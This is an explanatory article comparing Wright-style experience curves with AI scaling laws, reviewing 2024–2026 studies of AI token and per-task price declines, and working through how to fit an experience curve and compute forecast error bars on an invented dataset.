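# Experience curves and scaling laws as ways to forecast the cost and capability of AI

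## What experience curves and scaling laws are

An experience curve is a rule for forecasting a product's cost from the number of units already made. Each time that total doubles, the cost of one more unit falls by roughly the same percentage. A scaling law is a formula for forecasting how well an AI model will perform from the amount of computation used to train it. The experience curve comes from American aircraft factories of the 1930s, and the scaling law comes from machine-learning research of the past decade. Forecasters now use both to estimate what AI will cost and what it will be able to do. Both are power laws and look much the same on a chart, so they are easy to confuse, but they relate different quantities.

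### Wright's aircraft

Theodore P. Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright Corporation, published "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes" in 1936. He plotted the cost of an aeroplane against its place in the production sequence. According to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, his graphs showed cost falling steeply at first and then more gently, and the curves looked like straight lines on logarithmic scales. Wright had little data, with one series stopping short of 150 aircraft and another short of 40. Ouassou, Straus and colleagues (2021) report in *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* that labour hours per aircraft fell 20% with every doubling of the number built.

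Wright gave several reasons for the fall in cost. Workers became more proficient, fewer design changes interrupted them, machine setup time was spread over more aircraft, and better tooling let less skilled people do the work. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, notes that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve, and finds organisational learning clearly present in only one of his explanations. Mishina notes that Wright's reasons match, almost point for point, those Adam Smith gave in 1776 for the productivity of a pin factory, which Smith attributed to its scale. A factory that has made many units is usually also making them fast, so the data seldom show whether experience or scale lowered the cost.

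Later studies found the same pattern elsewhere, with different slopes. Mishina studied the Boeing plant in Seattle that built the B-17 bomber. The five aircraft that Boeing delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 direct labour hours each, and those delivered in August 1944 took 15,316. A simple fit to the monthly figures gives a fall of 27.9% per doubling. *Perspectives on learning by doing and learning by investing* (Groth, 2016) reproduces wartime data showing falls of 12% to 24% per doubling among American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships in the same war.

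### The power law

The straight line comes from the formula c = a·x^(−b), where c is the cost of the latest unit, x is cumulative output (all units produced so far, including that one), a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how fast cost falls. Taking logarithms gives log c = log a − b·log x, a straight line with slope −b. This is why people draw experience curves on log-log axes, where each step along either axis multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor.

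The exponent b is hard to interpret, so most authors quote the learning rate, the percentage fall in unit cost with each doubling of cumulative output. The learning rate equals 1 − 2^(−b), so a learning rate of 20% means b is about 0.32. Machine-learning engineers use the same term for an unrelated training setting.

If the first unit costs 100 and the learning rate is 20%, the second unit costs 80, the fourth 64 and the eighth 51. *Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964) gave managers a similar example, in which the eighth plane takes 80% as much labour as the fourth. Each further 20% fall requires more production than the last, so a maker that has built a thousand units must build another thousand to get the same percentage fall that its second unit brought.

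Accounts differ on which cost Wright meant. According to Mishina, he estimated the cost of the Nth aircraft, but according to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, a literature review, he described the average labour cost of all the aircraft up to the Nth. The choice matters because if the average cost of the first eight units is 51% of the first unit's cost, the eighth unit alone must cost only about 35% of the first. Ouassou and colleagues define the curve by the cost of one more unit, as does the worked example above.

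"Experience curve" is also a slightly broader term than "learning curve". The consulting firm BCG, which popularised the experience curve as a tool of business strategy, used "learning curve" only for labour and production inputs and "experience curve" for cost more broadly.

### Arrow and the time trend

Economists took up Wright's finding because they needed an account of technical progress. Growth models of the 1950s, such as Robert Solow's, had shown that the accumulation of machines could not explain the rise in living standards over two centuries, so economists assumed that technology also improved with the passage of time. Geanakoplos, in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, recounts Kenneth Arrow's objection in 1962 that projecting a trend was "basically a confession of ignorance" and gave a government nothing to act on. Arrow proposed instead that people learn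 by solving new problems that arise in production. He drew on Wright's finding that labour hours for the Nth airframe fall as N^(−1/3), which is a learning rate of about 21%.

Arrow also gives the example, quoted by Groth, of the Horndal iron works in Sweden, where output per hour of work rose by close to 2% a year for fifteen years without new investment. In Arrow's model, the economy's stock of knowledge grows as a power of cumulative investment. Firms produce that knowledge as a by-product of building equipment, and it spreads to other firms.

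The main alternative to the experience curve is still the rule that Arrow objected to, the time trend or generalised Moore's law, which holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each year regardless of how much is produced. The latter name comes from Gordon Moore's observation in 1965 that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at regular intervals. The two rules lead planners to different decisions. Ouassou and colleagues give the example of a computer model that chooses when to build power plants. If the model assumes a time trend, it may put off all investment for a decade to wait for lower prices, but on an experience curve the price does not drop unless somebody invests.

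The rule that cost falls with cumulative output and the rule that it falls with time often give the same forecast. When cumulative output grows by a constant percentage a year, each year brings the same fraction of a doubling, so cost falls by a roughly constant percentage a year, as BCG observed. If cumulative output doubles every two years and the learning rate is 20%, for example, cost falls by 10.6% a year, and a forecaster cannot tell from a chart of cost against time which rule applies.

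Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, studied American military production during the Second World War because output there had not grown so smoothly. Orders followed the needs of the war, and production rose sharply, levelled off and fell. Using monthly labour data for 152 products and plants, and unit costs for more than 500 military products, they attributed the fall in costs in roughly equal parts to experience and to a time trend. Results varied considerably between products. Labour hours on a Ford armoured car kept falling after monthly production collapsed in 1944, as an experience curve predicts, but at Boeing's Seattle plant hours per B-17 rose from their low of 15,316 to 21,357 by December 1944, as the plant cut production. An experience curve with a positive learning rate cannot produce such a rise, since cumulative output never shrinks.

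### Training, inference and the scaling law

A language model is a program that estimates which piece of text comes next, given the text so far. These pieces, called tokens, are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Large models have billions of them or more. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP. Inference is running the trained model to produce answers, and companies usually sell it at a price per million tokens.

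To find a scaling law, researchers train a series of increasingly large models on increasing amounts of text, measure each model's prediction error on text it did not see in training, and fit a curve to the results. No model can predict text perfectly, so the error has a floor. The part of the error above that floor falls as a power of the training compute, provided the developer divides the compute sensibly between a larger model and more text. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, reports that the exponents hold steady while the resources grow by a factor of a hundred thousand to a million. This steadiness encourages people to extend the curve to models nobody has trained yet.

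The table sets the three rules side by side.

| Rule | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis | One point on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience curve | Cumulative output of a factory or a whole industry | Cost of one unit | The latest unit, after all those before it |
| Time trend | Calendar date | Cost of one unit | The product in a given year |
| Scaling law | Compute in a single training run | Prediction error | One finished model |

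The two power laws predict different things. Suppose a company trains ten models one after another, using the same method and the same compute for each. If cumulative output is counted in training runs, an experience curve with a 20% learning rate predicts that the tenth run will cost 48% as much as the first. A scaling law predicts about the same error for all ten models, because each used the same compute. If the company instead trains a single model with ten times the compute of one of those runs, the scaling law predicts a lower error, but not what a unit of compute will cost.

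### Tokens in place of aircraft

Novikov, a control theorist at the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, treats experience curves and scaling laws as the same thing. He says that anyone who plans a large training run is already applying Wright's rule "with tokens in place of aircraft". He supports this with a model in which a learner meets situations at random and masters each one the first time it comes up. Common situations come up early, so the remaining error comes from increasingly rare ones. If all situations are equally frequent, the error falls exponentially. If their frequencies follow a power law, with the kth most common situation having a probability proportional to k^(−(1+β)), the error also falls as a power law, with exponent β/(1+β). Novikov reports that researchers reached this formula independently in studies of debugging, assembly and repair work and in the theory of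 neural networks. When β is 0.5, the exponent is 1/3, the figure Arrow took from the airframe makers.

The floor in the scaling law is also a weak objection, because an experience curve can have one too. Ouassou and colleagues describe an experience curve in which part of the cost, such as that of a long-mature component, never falls. Its formula is also a power law above a floor.

The claim fails because training tokens are not comparable to the aircraft in Wright's curve. A factory makes and sells aircraft, whereas a model takes in training tokens, so they are more like the aluminium. The tokens a company sells at inference are more like aircraft, but the scaling law for training does not count them. Wright's curve also follows one producer or industry over time, while a scaling law compares separate runs that could all take place in the same week. Novikov himself distinguishes error as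 a function of the number of examples, the number of steps in the calculation, and the resources committed, and he warns that mixing these up causes confusion. Only the curve over examples describes a learner gaining experience in Wright's sense. The scaling law is the curve over resources, which he classes as a problem of allocation.

His own conclusion weakens the claim further. He shows that three different mechanisms produce power-law curves that nobody could tell apart in practice, so the shape of a curve doesn't show what produced it. A good record for experience curves in aircraft or solar panels is therefore not evidence that a scaling law will hold at the next size of model, or vice versa. He acknowledges that his model also leaves out generalisation, the ability to handle new situations, without which a language model would be of little use.

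### What each rule still needs

An experience curve gives the cost of a unit, so a forecaster needs a unit that stays the same. The B-17 stayed nearly the same after Boeing froze its basic design in 1941, but a million tokens may come from a much better model this year than last. One remedy is to track the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given score on a benchmark, a standard test. Curves for several scores then describe cost and capability together, but only for scores that some model has already reached. More generally, Ouassou and colleagues point out that the curve holds only once a technology is on the market, and that its cost may even rise before then. An experience curve alone therefore cannot predict when a new capability will arrive.

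Forecasters can extrapolate a scaling law beyond existing models, but it contains no prices. To estimate the cost of reaching a given error, they also need the price of computation, its trend, and the rate of algorithmic progress, which is the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given level of performance. They must separately estimate how prediction error relates to abilities people care about, such as fixing a software bug. The price of using the model requires another calculation because it depends on inference costs as well as training costs.

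Neither rule includes time as a variable. Forecasting for a given date therefore requires a forecast of cumulative output for the experience curve or of training compute for the scaling law, and any error in that forecast carries over into the result. A forecaster can also combine the rules, for example by using an experience curve to predict the future price of chips for a scaling-law estimate.

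## Choosing which AI price to forecast and measuring it

A forecaster must first choose which AI price to forecast. The models that produce a million tokens keep improving, so whether the price has fallen depends on what the forecaster holds constant. Researchers who measured AI prices in 2026 found yearly changes ranging from a slight rise to a thirteenfold fall. Much of that spread comes from the choice of price series, of which five are in common use.

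### Five prices in one small market

An invented market shows how the five differ. It starts with two models, one small and one large. A year later both are still on sale at their old prices, alongside two better models.

| Model | Benchmark score | Price per million tokens | On sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old small | 40 | $1 | Both years |
| Old large | 60 | $10 | Both years |
| New small | 60 | $1 | Second year only |
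| New large | 80 | $10 | Second year only |

The posted price of an unchanged model has stayed the same, so a matched-model index, which compares each product only with itself, shows no change.

The fixed-performance price is the lowest price at which any model reaches a given score. For a score of 60, it has fallen from $10 to $1.

The quality-adjusted, or hedonic, price lies between these two. A researcher finds it by regressing the logarithm of price on quality and date, then reading the price change at constant quality from the date terms. In this market, this price falls by half, much less than tenfold, because the old models, now poor value, stay in the sample and count as much as the new ones.

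The average price paid is total spending divided by total tokens, so it depends on what buyers do. If buyers split their tokens evenly between the two old models, they pay $5.50 on average. If each buyer then moves to the new model at the price they already pay, the average stays at $5.50. If the large model's buyers instead decide a score of 60 is still enough, the average drops to $1.

The price per completed task also depends on how many tokens a model uses to finish the job. If the new small model is ten times cheaper per token than the old large one but needs four times as many tokens, the task becomes only 2.5 times cheaper.

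### Posted prices

Developers seldom change the price of a model already on sale. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, assembled 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, mostly from archived web pages. From January 2025 to July 2026, the prices of unchanged models fell about 7% a year.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked 358 model versions weekly from February 2024 to October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to most developers' models. Their price index fell 14% a year when they counted every version equally. It rose about 11% a year when they weighted versions by tokens sold, because the heavily used Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash became more expensive after launching at low prices. List prices changed in only 3.5% of the weekly observations.

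When prices do change, the change can be large. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026), OpenAI announced its small model GPT-5.6 Luna on 26 June 2026 at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, then cut both prices by 80% on 30 July. A forecast of no change would have been right for most models that summer, but for Luna it would have been five times the actual price.

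Some analysts compare the posted prices of successive models in the same class. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, fitted exponential curves to 62 launch and list prices from 2020 to 2026. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models, but the curves explained only 19% and 31% of the variation. The flagship curve explained 3%, too little to give a usable trend. The classes also overlap, since Du defines GPT-4 as a flagship but also starts the mid-tier price path with it. This type of series holds neither the model nor its quality constant, so it's hard to say what a forecast from it would predict.

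### Holding quality constant

A hedonic index needs one number for the quality of each model. No benchmark covers every model, so Zhu estimated a capability score from 4,605 results on 64 benchmarks, using a method from educational testing:

logit(s) = a(θ − d) + error

Here s is a model's score as a proportion, θ its capability, d the difficulty of the benchmark, and a how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The price regression is then

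log p = α + βθ + δ + error

where β is the extra price that goes with extra capability and δ is a separate term for each month. The change in δ over time is the price change at constant capability.

Zhu's main estimate is a fall of 51 log points a year, or about 40%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. (A log point is a change of 0.01 in the natural logarithm, or close to one percent for small changes.) The average posted price of the models on sale rose by 7 log points a year, but their average capability rose too. Based on the regression's estimate of how price varies with capability, that gain was equivalent to a price fall of 58 log points a year, so the whole decline comes from buyers getting better models for similar money.

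The estimate is fragile in two ways. First, capability is itself estimated with error, and Zhu does not know which of three standard corrections is right. They give falls of 51, 75 and 89 log points a year. Second, benchmark questions can leak into training data and inflate a model's score. Zhu's tests flagged possible contamination in six of the ten benchmarks that tie the capability scale together across generations of models. Without those six, the corrections give falls of 34, 35 and 38 log points a year, respectively. Removing the benchmarks therefore lowers the estimate by 40 and 51 log points under two of the corrections. Under the correction Zhu had chosen in advance, the reduction is 17 log points, and its interval includes zero.

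This is odd because dropping the six hardly changed the ranking of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But a price index uses the distances between models as well as their order. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 rank three models in the same order as scores of 1, 2 and 10, but imply very different amounts of progress. Agreement between leaderboards is therefore only weak evidence that a price series built on them is reliable.

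The decline also came in steps. February and September 2025 together account for half of it. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the data in February, and GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano in September. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. Zhu warns that a rate fitted to such a short and uneven period does not support forecasts of later months.

A single month's data can also distort the rate. The first version of Zhu's paper reported a price fall of 73 log points a year because its data included August 2026, the only month with prices from live web pages instead of archived ones. The 203 models priced in both July and August had a median price change of zero. Most of August's listings were new to the data, so the change in the index came from the change of source. Zhu now ends the series in July.

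Zhang and colleagues found that quality-adjusted prices fell faster, by 71% a year. Their regression weights each model by the number of tokens sold and controls for its speed, how much text it can take in, whether it is a reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps before answering), and whether its developer has published its parameters.

### The cheapest way to reach a score

The research organisation Epoch AI tracks the price of reaching a fixed level of performance. In a 2025 study, it took the score of a model such as GPT-4 on one of six benchmarks and fitted a line through the prices of successively cheaper models that scored at least as high. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score and benchmark. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, fell 40-fold a year.

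The fastest rates of price decline rest on little data. In Epoch's price list, the steepest trend is for the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond. It covers four models over seven months, during which the price fell from $7.50 to $0.12 per million tokens. Extrapolating that 62-fold fall to a full year gives the rate of roughly 900-fold. The slowest trend, for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on a general-knowledge test, covers six models over nineteen months. Epoch was unsure whether the fastest declines would last.

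Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, repeated the exercise for Epoch with five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman measured the cost of answering a benchmark question instead of the price per token, which accounts for the number of tokens a model uses as well as their price. The cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

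Roodman and Bye (2026) give an example in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of that report. A model in OpenAI's o3 series, released in January 2025, could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Just under eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% at about the end of that period, so one pricing decision may account for a factor of five in the fall.

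The cost of reaching a given score falls at different rates by subject, from 7- to 10-fold a year on games to 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. The rate varies far more with how long ago a model first reached the score. At first the cost falls 66% a quarter, equivalent to 75-fold a year, but two years later it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a score can charge a premium until competitors match it.

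A forecaster who ignores the slowing will underestimate the early fall in cost and overestimate the later one. The average rate implies a 169-fold fall over any two years. If the rate instead slows steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold a year over the first two years after a score is reached, the cost of that score falls about 350-fold in that time. If the rate then stays at 4.7-fold a year, the cost falls only another 22-fold over the next two years.

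### The cost of a finished task

Cost per question is close to a price per completed task if the task is a benchmark question. Other attempts to measure a price per task give mixed results. Epoch checked its 2025 rates of decline in token prices against the full cost of running each test, and the blog Simian Words quotes its finding that token prices and test costs fell at similar speeds. The largest gap among six trends was between a 200-fold yearly fall in test cost and a 400-fold yearly fall in token price. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a post of August 2026, uses costs per task measured by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and estimates that a fixed level of ability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier.

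Zhu also tried to build a quality-adjusted price per task but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen. The three versions of the series give a fall of 48 log points a year and rises of 31 and 79, and every interval includes zero. Artificial Analysis had counted the tokens each model uses only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to all earlier months. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models that were ever the cheapest way to reach a score in Epoch's work. Zhu has since withdrawn the result on the price per task that appeared in the paper's first version. Because Zhu could not measure the price per task, these results are not evidence against a fall in that price.

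### The rates in one unit

The table converts the main estimates to a common scale. A factor of 2 means that the price halves in a year.

| Series | Source | Yearly change | Factor per year | Fall in log points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged models, weighted by use | Zhang and colleagues | Up 11% | 0.9 | −10 |
| Unchanged models, equal weights | Zhu | Down 7% | 1.07 | 7 |
| Unchanged models, equal weights | Zhang and colleagues | Down 14% | 1.2 | 15 |
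| Average price paid, 2024–2026 | Zhang and colleagues | Down 17% | 1.2 | 19 |
| Posted price, economy models | Du | Down 47% | 1.9 | 63 |
| Quality-adjusted, equal weights | Zhu | Down 40% (29–59%) | 1.7 (1.4–2.4) | 51 (34–89) |
| Quality-adjusted, weighted by use | Zhang and colleagues | Down 71% | 3.4 | 124 |
| Fixed performance, two years on | Roodman and Bye | Down 79% | 4.7 | 155 |
| Fixed performance, average | Roodman and Bye | Down 92% | 13 | 256 |
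| Fixed performance, newly reached | Roodman and Bye | Down 99% | 75 | 432 |

The difference between 7% and 40% comes from new models. A matched-model index compares a new model only with its own later price, so it misses the improvement the model brings at launch. In the three months when Zhu's index moved most, models already on sale changed it by at most 0.2 log points, and new models accounted for the rest.

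Weighting explains part of the gap between 40% and 71%. Zhu gives a model that nobody uses the same weight as a popular one. For 56 models with usage data for 2025, weighting by tokens raised the fall in quality-adjusted prices from 194 to 307 log points a year. The two studies also cover different periods and hold different features constant, so we can't say exactly how much of the gap comes from weighting.

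The difference between 71% and 13-fold arises mostly because a fixed-performance price counts only the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while a hedonic index covers the whole market, including models no longer worth buying. Some of the difference also comes from including scores that models have only just reached, whose prices fall fastest.

Even after these steps, a discrepancy remains between Zhu's results and Epoch's. Zhu also followed the cheapest model above each of two fixed capability levels and found falls of only 1.6-fold and 2.3-fold a year. Slower falls are expected because several models had already reached both levels by January 2025, but these are still well below Epoch's 4.7-fold for two-year-old scores. The difference between price per token and cost per question may explain this, but Zhu's data cover too little of Epoch's sample to test it.

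### What firms paid in 2026

The prices actually paid for tokens fell quickly in 2026, after the slow decline in the long-run average. Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, calculates what American businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic per million tokens. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that this price fell 41%, from a peak of $1.15 in March to 68 cents in early September. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) puts the peak at $1.22 in late February and the fall by late October at 48%. An index from the data firm Silicon Data fell 54%, from $2.07 in late May to under $1. All of these figures start from a peak, which exaggerates the trend. The fall did continue, though. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports a further drop of 21% in Ramp's average price over a month.

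Analysts quoted by Phillips attribute the falling average price to a move to cheaper open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, along with price cuts and heavier use of stored text. Open-weight models can't explain the fall in Ramp's index, which covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers did switch to cheaper models from these two companies, and the share of usage going to the most capable models fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. But in October those models' share of spending rose slightly, to 69.5%, while the average price kept falling, so switching to cheaper models is unlikely to be the main cause that month.

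The price of stored text deserves more attention than it usually gets, because AI agents, programs that call a model many times to finish one job, resend the same instructions and files at each step. Providers keep this text in a cache and charge much less for reading it. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that a fresh input token costs nearly 8 times as much as a cached one on average, and an output token 28 times as much. Input made up 99% of the tokens agents used in October.

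The average price per token depends on the mix of input, cached input and output. Zhu, like many analysts, blends three parts input with one part output. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's larger model, costs $5 per million tokens of input, $30 of output and $0.50 of cached input, so its average price on that blend is $11.25. For an agent whose tokens are 90% cached input, 9% fresh input and 1% output, the average is $1.20. On OpenRouter, agents paid $1.00 per million tokens in early January, while human users paid $0.82. By the week of 9 November, agents paid $0.12 and human users paid $0.41.

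Between early January and late November 2026, the number of paid tokens on OpenRouter grew 52-fold, spending grew 8.4-fold, and the average price fell 84%. This is hard to reconcile with the 17% annual fall that Zhang and colleagues found on the same marketplace from 2024 to 2026. Either the average price rose before 2026, as buyers adopted more expensive models, or the two calculations treat cached tokens differently. Either way, a trend fitted to the longer period would have greatly underestimated the price fall in 2026.

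### Subsidies and benchmarks

One objection to all these series is that AI companies sell below cost. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, argues that investors' money pays for part of the fall in price and that the curve would be much flatter with companies' losses added back. Subsidies do lower prices, but they affect the trend less than the objection suggests, because a subsidy that covers a constant share of cost leaves the rate of decline unchanged and only a growing one speeds it up. If a company charges the full cost in one year and half the cost in the next, the subsidy turns a 6.5-fold fall in cost into a 13-fold fall in price. If cost did not fall at all, the company would have to charge 1/13 of its cost after one year and 1/169 after two to keep prices falling 13-fold a year.

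Shrinking profit margins can also make prices fall faster, even without a subsidy. Du notes that DeepSeek entered the market for reasoning models at $0.55 per million input tokens when OpenAI's o1 cost $15, and takes this as a sign that the earlier price reflected market power. Such a fall can happen only once, because margins cannot keep shrinking after they reach zero. I expect prices to track costs more closely over several years than over several months, but none of the price series can confirm this because none includes costs.

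The other objection is that answering benchmark questions differs from doing useful work. Another reader, commenting as Mira, notes that production work also needs retries, software around the model, checks, and a person to sign off the result. The cost of these need not fall with the price of tokens. If a job takes $1 of tokens and $4 of human checking, a 13-fold fall in the token price cuts the total from $5 to $4.08, or 18%. Contamination is a further problem, because a cheap model that has seen the test questions will seem to match a better one. Roodman and Bye accept that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy and ask readers not to treat their numbers as exact.

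### Matching the series to the question

The price series should hold constant whatever the user of the forecast will hold constant. A firm that has built a product on one model and won't switch should forecast that model's posted price. That price will most likely stay the same, with a small chance of a large cut. The firm should also plan for the model's retirement, since Zhang and colleagues find that developers typically stop serving a version after sixteen months.

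An investor forecasting a developer's revenue, or a finance department setting next year's budget, needs to forecast the average price paid per token and the number of tokens. A quality-adjusted price would mislead them, because buyers may spend the savings on better models. A statistical agency that wants to remove price changes from measures of output should instead use the quality-adjusted price and publish its range across methods.

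To forecast when an existing ability will become cheap enough for a new use, a forecaster needs the price of a fixed level of performance. How fast that price falls depends on how long ago a model first reached that level. A 13-fold annual decline is probably too slow for the first year after a score reached this quarter, and it is much too fast for a score reached in 2024. To forecast whether AI will be cheaper than a worker, the forecaster also has to add the cost of checking and retries, which needs a separate forecast.

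## Fitting an experience curve and giving it error bars

Fitting an experience curve to a cost series takes a few lines of arithmetic. Working out how wrong the forecast could be takes more thought, and forecasters often skip it. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) gives a method for both and explains why an experience curve and a time trend so often give the same forecast.

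### From costs to a learning rate

The method needs yearly figures for unit cost and cumulative output. The table gives both for an invented product whose cumulative output doubles every year.

| Year | Unit cost | Cumulative output | Change in log cost (Y) | Change in log output (X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100.00 | 100 | | |
| 1 | $81.87 | 200 | −0.20 | 0.69 |
| 2 | $36.79 | 400 | −0.80 | 0.69 |
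| 3 | $22.31 | 800 | −0.50 | 0.69 |
| 4 | $10.03 | 1,600 | −0.80 | 0.69 |
| 5 | $8.21 | 3,200 | −0.20 | 0.69 |

The forecaster takes the natural logarithm of each figure and calculates its change from one year to the next. In these terms the experience curve is

Y = −b·X + noise

and least squares gives the exponent:

b = −Σ(X·Y) / Σ(X²)

The line has no intercept because, on an experience curve, cost should not change in a year without production. In the table, Y averages −0.50 and X is always 0.69, so b is 0.72. The learning rate is 1 − 2^(−0.72), or 39%.

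The forecaster also needs K, the standard deviation of the noise. It is the square root of S / (m − 1), where S is the sum of the squared differences between each year's Y and the line's prediction, and m is the number of yearly changes. Here m is 5 and K is 0.30, so in a typical year the cost ends up about 30% above or below what the curve predicts from the previous year's cost.

A forecast starts from the latest cost and follows the curve to the projected cumulative output. If cumulative output doubles in each of the next three years, log cost falls by 3 × 0.50 = 1.5, taking the cost from $8.21 to $1.83.

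### Why changes and not levels

Many forecasters fit a line directly to log cost and log cumulative output instead of using the yearly changes. For the invented product, that line accounts for 98% of the variation in log cost (R² = 0.98), but it puts the latest cost at $7.22 when the actual cost is $8.21. A forecast read off the line therefore starts 12% too low, and it reaches $1.38 after three years instead of $1.83.

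The two fits make different assumptions about shocks. Suppose a shortage raises this year's cost 20% above the line. In the fit to levels, the shock is temporary, so next year's cost should return to the line. In the fit to changes, the higher cost becomes the new starting point, and later shocks add to it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, also fitted changes when modelling cost as a trend over time, and found that this gave more accurate forecasts on average than fitting levels, especially for the near future.

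A good fit to levels can also be spurious. Any two series that move steadily in one direction will fit each other well, even if they are unrelated. For example, the price of computer memory would probably fit the cumulative output of milk. Lafond and colleagues found a standard warning sign of this in about half of their 51 products, where the errors in neighbouring years were too similar for such a high R². They did not test rigorously for spurious fits because most of their series were too short.

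Fitting the curve to changes in cost and output can still produce a learning rate where experience had no effect. When output grows at a nearly constant rate, the slope of a line through the origin is roughly the average fall in cost divided by the average growth in output. Fitting the cost of computer memory against milk output would therefore still give a learning rate. The fit to changes gives a better starting point and more realistic error bars, but it cannot show that experience caused the fall in cost.

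### The time trend and Sahal's result

Fitting a time trend is easier. The yearly trend μ is the average of Y, and K is the standard deviation of Y around that average. Adding up the yearly changes cancels every cost except the first and the last, so the trend is

μ = (latest log cost − first log cost) / m

The costs between the first and last affect only K, so an unusual price at either end distorts the trend. This is why measuring a fall from a peak exaggerates the trend. For the invented product, μ is −0.50 and K is 0.30, and the forecast for three years ahead is again $1.83.

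The two forecasts match because of a result that Sahal published in 1979. Suppose cumulative output grows at a constant rate r, so that X equals r every year. Putting r into the experience curve gives

Y = −b·r + noise

This is a time trend with μ = −b·r. Conversely, if cost falls by a constant percentage a year for reasons unrelated to production, a forecaster who fits an experience curve will still find an exponent of −μ/r. Both rules then fit the past equally well, with the same K, so no statistical test on these data can distinguish them.

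Real products come close to this case. For solar panels, Lafond and colleagues estimate b at 0.38 and r at 0.318, which multiply to 0.121, the same as the time trend fitted to the prices alone. The experience curve leaves slightly less noise (0.145 against 0.153), so its error bars are slightly narrower.

Cumulative output often grows steadily even when yearly output is erratic, because a running total smooths out good and bad years. *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) shows that, in its model, growth in the total always varies less than growth in yearly output. Lafond and colleagues give an approximate formula: if yearly output grows at an average rate g, the standard deviation of growth in the total is √tanh(g/2) times that of growth in yearly output. This ratio is about 22% when output grows 10% a year. It is 58% when output doubles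 every year, because recent production makes up much more of the total. Fast-growing products therefore offer a better chance of telling the two rules apart.

### The width of the error bars

The error in a time-trend forecast has two sources. Over τ years, τ new shocks arrive, each with variance K², so together they add K²τ. The trend is also only an estimate. As the average of m noisy changes, it has a variance of K²/m, and projecting it τ years ahead multiplies its error by τ and the variance by τ². The total is

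variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

For the invented product three years ahead, the variance is 0.09 × (3 + 9/5) = 0.43. The standard deviation is about 0.66 in logarithms, so the actual cost could easily be above or below the forecast by a factor of 1.9. Future shocks account for 62% of the variance, and uncertainty about the trend accounts for the rest.

The table shows how this factor grows, with K at 0.3 throughout.

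| Years ahead | 5 yearly changes | 20 yearly changes | Trend known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.6 |

More historical data helps a great deal with a forecast for the next decade but only a little with one for next year. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) point out in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the two sources of error are equal when the forecast horizon τ equals the length of the data record m. When the horizon is longer than the record, most of the error comes from the estimated trend.

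This is also why an error range for the learning rate alone is too narrow for a cost forecast. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), a guide to estimating fusion plant costs, describes fitting a line to log-transformed data and resampling the data to get a range for the exponent. That range includes uncertainty about the slope but not about future shocks.

The formula treats K as known, but K is also an estimate, and with only five changes it can be too low by chance. Farmer and Lafond show that forecast errors, divided by the estimated K, follow Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution. With five changes, a 95% range therefore extends 2.78 standard deviations either way instead of 1.96. For the invented product, the range three years ahead is $0.30 to $11.36. It includes prices above today's $8.21, even though the cost has fallen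 39% a year for five years. The chance that the price will be higher than today's is about 4%.

Shocks also tend to persist, so a year of unusually fast progress often precedes another, which widens the errors further. The strength of this effect is hard to measure in a short series, so Lafond and colleagues use the same autocorrelation parameter, 0.19, for every product. This raises the standard deviation in the example from 0.66 to 0.73. Farmer and Lafond needed a value of 0.63 to match the errors they observed with time trends, which would raise the standard deviation to 0.81. Way and colleagues kept 0.19 for all their energy technologies because fitting another parameter to each short series makes forecasts worse.

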